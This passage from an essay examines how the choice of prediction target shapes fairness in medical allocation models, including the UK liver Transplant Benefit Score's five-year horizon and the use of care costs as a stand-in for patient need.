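The older patient gets the liver under the five-year score, and the younger patient would get it if the score counted the whole lifetime. The developers chose five years because they had the data for it. A patient group warned in 2015, before the scheme began, that the limit understated the benefit to younger people.

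A liver specialist told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than those over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it has to make difficult decisions and that the system saves lives. Narayanan and colleagues agree that the system has saved more lives than the previous one. Under the new system, death rates on the waiting list also became similar across age groups.

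The five-year limit also weakens the score's comparison of survival with and without a transplant. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so predicted survival with a transplant is around 4.5 years out of five for most groups and hardly affects the ranking. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon patients would die without a transplant, although its developers had promoted it as also accounting for survival after one.

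The score also predicted that patients with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than otherwise identical patients without cancer. For most of the first three years, patients with liver cancer rarely received livers through it. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) called for greater transparency.

Narayanan and colleagues compare this with the asthma pattern but suggest a different cause. The developers used separate data for patients with and without cancer, and the patients with cancer may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Nobody has shown that extra care explains the result.

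NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, partly to correct the problem for cancer patients. The age problem remained, and a review later proposed larger changes. A draft of that review recommended that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable, take quality of life into account and let patients appeal. The charity PSC Support responded to the draft in September 2025 in *NLOS*. It supports people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease often diagnosed in early adulthood.

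Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, a co-author of the 2023 letter, would help lead its implementation. However, *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) still describes the Transplant Benefit Score as part of the current scheme. The score applies to livers donated after brain death. When a liver is donated after circulatory death, the transplant centre chooses the patient.

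### Cost of care as a measure of need

Some injustice comes from choosing the wrong kind of label, a problem that is easier to correct. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial model that American health systems used to select patients for extra support from nurses and social workers. The model predicted the cost of a patient's future care, on the assumption that caring for people with greater needs costs more.

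As Coots and colleagues summarise the findings, Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same costs, so the model predicted its label, cost, well in both groups. But at the score that qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, partly because of unequal access to care, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that a label combining health with cost would direct more support to Black patients.

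The health systems already had records of illness, so developers could largely correct the problem by choosing a different label. A count of chronic illnesses is still an imperfect measure of need, since it misses undiagnosed illness and does not show who would benefit most from a nurse's help. Choosing a different label would not correct the futility model, because hospitals have no record of how group B would have fared under good care.

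### How an unfair model can pass a fairness test

Researchers usually test fairness by comparing a model's predictions with recorded outcomes in each group. One common criterion, called sufficiency, requires that patients with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group:

E[Y | score, group] = E[Y | score]

The futility model meets this criterion on the recorded outcomes. Very ill patients in group B and gravely ill patients in group A all score 95%, and 95% of each set died. Under good care, 75% of these group B patients and 95% of these group A patients would die, so the model does not meet the criterion on the target.

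Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, study when this happens. When the true outcome influences the recorded label, as illness influences spending, they call the label unbiased if a patient's group provides no further information about it once the true outcome is known. Cost fails this condition because equally ill Black and white patients have different costs.

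In a simulation of 10,000 people in two groups, researchers trained a model on each of several labels, using half of the data for training and half for testing. A model trained on a biased label met the sufficiency criterion for that label but violated it for the true outcome. Models trained on the true outcome did the opposite. A developer who tested fairness against the biased label would therefore reject the fair model and keep the unfair one.

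Mhasawade and colleagues used synthetic data, released by Obermeyer's team, that imitates the original records. They first trained a model to predict cost without using race. At the same score, white patients had higher costs and Black patients had more chronic illnesses. Adding race to the model made the two groups' costs about equal at the same score, which looked fairer, but it widened the gap in chronic illness.

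They could see this only because they had a second label, chronic illness, which they assumed was unbiased. Their method needs at least one such label. Usually no such label exists for mortality under ideal care, although outcomes from a trial that provided a high standard of care might work.

Other fairness measures have different weaknesses. A test that compared only the share of each group in the top tier would have missed the problem with the SOFA rules, because those shares were nearly equal. Miller and colleagues found it by comparing survival within the tiers.

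Comparing error rates between the groups would suggest a problem with the futility model. With 100 patients in each cell of the table, doctors would consider stopping treatment for 5 of group A's 30 recorded survivors and all 6 of group B's. But error rates can also differ when a model is accurate and one group is at higher risk, so the difference alone is not enough to identify the cause.

Paulus and Kent show why with a test that correctly identifies 80% of people who will have an outcome and 80% of those who won't. In a group where 20% will have the outcome, half of those who test positive will have it. In a group where 30% will have it, about 63% of those who test positive will. For a positive result to mean the same in both groups, the second group's false positive rate would have to be about 39%, compared with 20% in the first. Unless its predictions are perfect, no model can have both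 equal error rates and positive results that mean the same across groups with different outcome rates.

Forcing a fairness measure to be equal across groups can also harm patients. Coots and colleagues consider screening for lung cancer at a risk of 2%, above which the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In their data, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people were above this threshold, as were about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people. Screening 62% of every group would require raising the threshold to about 2.6% for Black people, so some who would benefit would not be screened. The threshold for Asian and Hispanic people would fall to about 1.2%, and many low-risk people would have scans they were better off without.

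### Does correcting the target improve both accuracy and fairness?

Tal argues that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness can disappear when accuracy means closeness to the target. Researchers often describe the two as competing goals because adjusting a model to make it fairer usually worsens its fit to the labels. In the pneumonia case, correcting the model so that asthma patients get priority would make its predictions more accurate for the decision and direct care to those who need it.

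The example of the invented hospital supports this argument, because a model that predicted risk under ordinary care would put asthma patients ahead of the others, as their illness warrants. Correcting the futility model would have a similar double benefit for group B.

Part of Tal's claim, however, is true by definition. He says that fairness criteria built into the target become part of the standard for accuracy, so meeting them counts as being more accurate. People who disagree about fairness will then disagree about the target, and Tal accepts that his approach leaves such conflicts to be resolved. The fairness criteria can also still conflict with each other, because two groups can differ in their risk under equal care just as they can in recorded outcomes.

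An accurate prediction can also carry past injustice into a new decision. Some triage systems lowered the priority of patients who had serious chronic illnesses as well as high SOFA scores, to save people with more years to live. When Miller and colleagues included this rule in the Pennsylvania system, it lowered priority in 9.6% of Black patients' stays and 6.8% of white patients'. Even if the rule predicts long-term survival correctly, it may further disadvantage people whose health has suffered from poverty or poor access to care.

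Models that predict the years of life gained from lung cancer screening raise the same concern, because Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy. Using the life expectancy they would have in a more equal society would avoid penalising them for existing inequality, but it would overstate the years that screening is likely to give them now.

Tal's claim is most convincing when the doctor and patient want the same thing. Paulus and Kent call a decision "polar" if patients would always prefer a prediction at one end of the scale, as when a high score gets a patient a scarce organ. Choosing whether to take a statin is not polar, because an overestimate could lead to needless treatment and an underestimate could leave the patient unprotected. Paulus and Kent argue that an unbiased prediction is enough for a non-polar choice like this. When patients compete for a liver or a bed, accurate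 predictions don't settle whose claim should come first.

A patient's risk is also different from how much they would benefit from treatment. Suppose one patient has a 95% chance of survival with intensive care and 90% without it. Another has a 70% chance with it and 20% without. A triage rule based on survival with intensive care favours the first patient, although the second gains ten times as much. Correcting SOFA for race would not change this.

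Choosing by benefit is controversial too. According to *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, there is still no consensus on whether liver allocation should consider benefit. Narayanan and colleagues object that maximising years of life builds a utilitarian view into the system, leaving little room for other considerations. Some people think, for example, that patients born with liver disease have a stronger claim than those whose drinking damaged their liver.

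### Who should specify the target?

Counterfactual targets and recorded outcomes both involve value judgements, which weakens the objection that counterfactual targets let developers bring their own values into a prediction that should be neutral. For a counterfactual target, someone has to decide which care to treat as equal, for how long and for whom, and people can easily disagree because "all else equal" is ambiguous. Using recorded deaths to judge futility accepts existing differences in care as the standard, and the five-year limit on the liver score favoured older patients without anyone openly arguing that it should. However, counterfactual predictions are harder to check, so developers have more opportunity to hide a preference in a technical assumption.

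Paulus and Kent describe two views of fairness from American discrimination law that lead to different prediction targets. On one view, decision makers should treat similar individuals alike whatever their group, which fits predicting their risk under the same care from now on. On the other, decisions should reduce inequality between groups, which may require accounting for the effects of earlier injustice.

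Doctors can't assume that the public shares their values, or that the members of either group agree with each other. *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* reports a lack of consensus about rationing. But both health professionals and lay people were less inclined to give low priority to someone with a short life expectancy if that person also belonged to a minority group, had a disability or lived in poverty. A score based only on expected years of life leaves out this concern.

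For decisions about one person's treatment, the patient and doctor should choose the outcome and the options to compare. Rationing affects people who will never meet the doctor, so a public body should specify the target after consulting patients, clinicians and others affected. Tal recommends this, and Paulus and Kent would also include model developers and experts in law, ethics and policy. Developers should then explain which versions of the target the data can support and report the assumptions behind the estimates.

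Consultation does not guarantee a better system. The UK scheme went ahead with the five-year limit despite the patient group's warning. Narayanan and colleagues describe a more successful public process for matching kidneys in the United States, but it took ten years, during which a far worse system stayed in use. Patients therefore also need a way to challenge a target once a system is running.

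PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) asks for peer review of the liver score's calculation and publication of the consultation results. A public calculator would also help. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient whose case the *Financial Times* investigated, learned how strongly the score depended on age from a web calculator built by a surgeon and his team. The health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand how the score worked.
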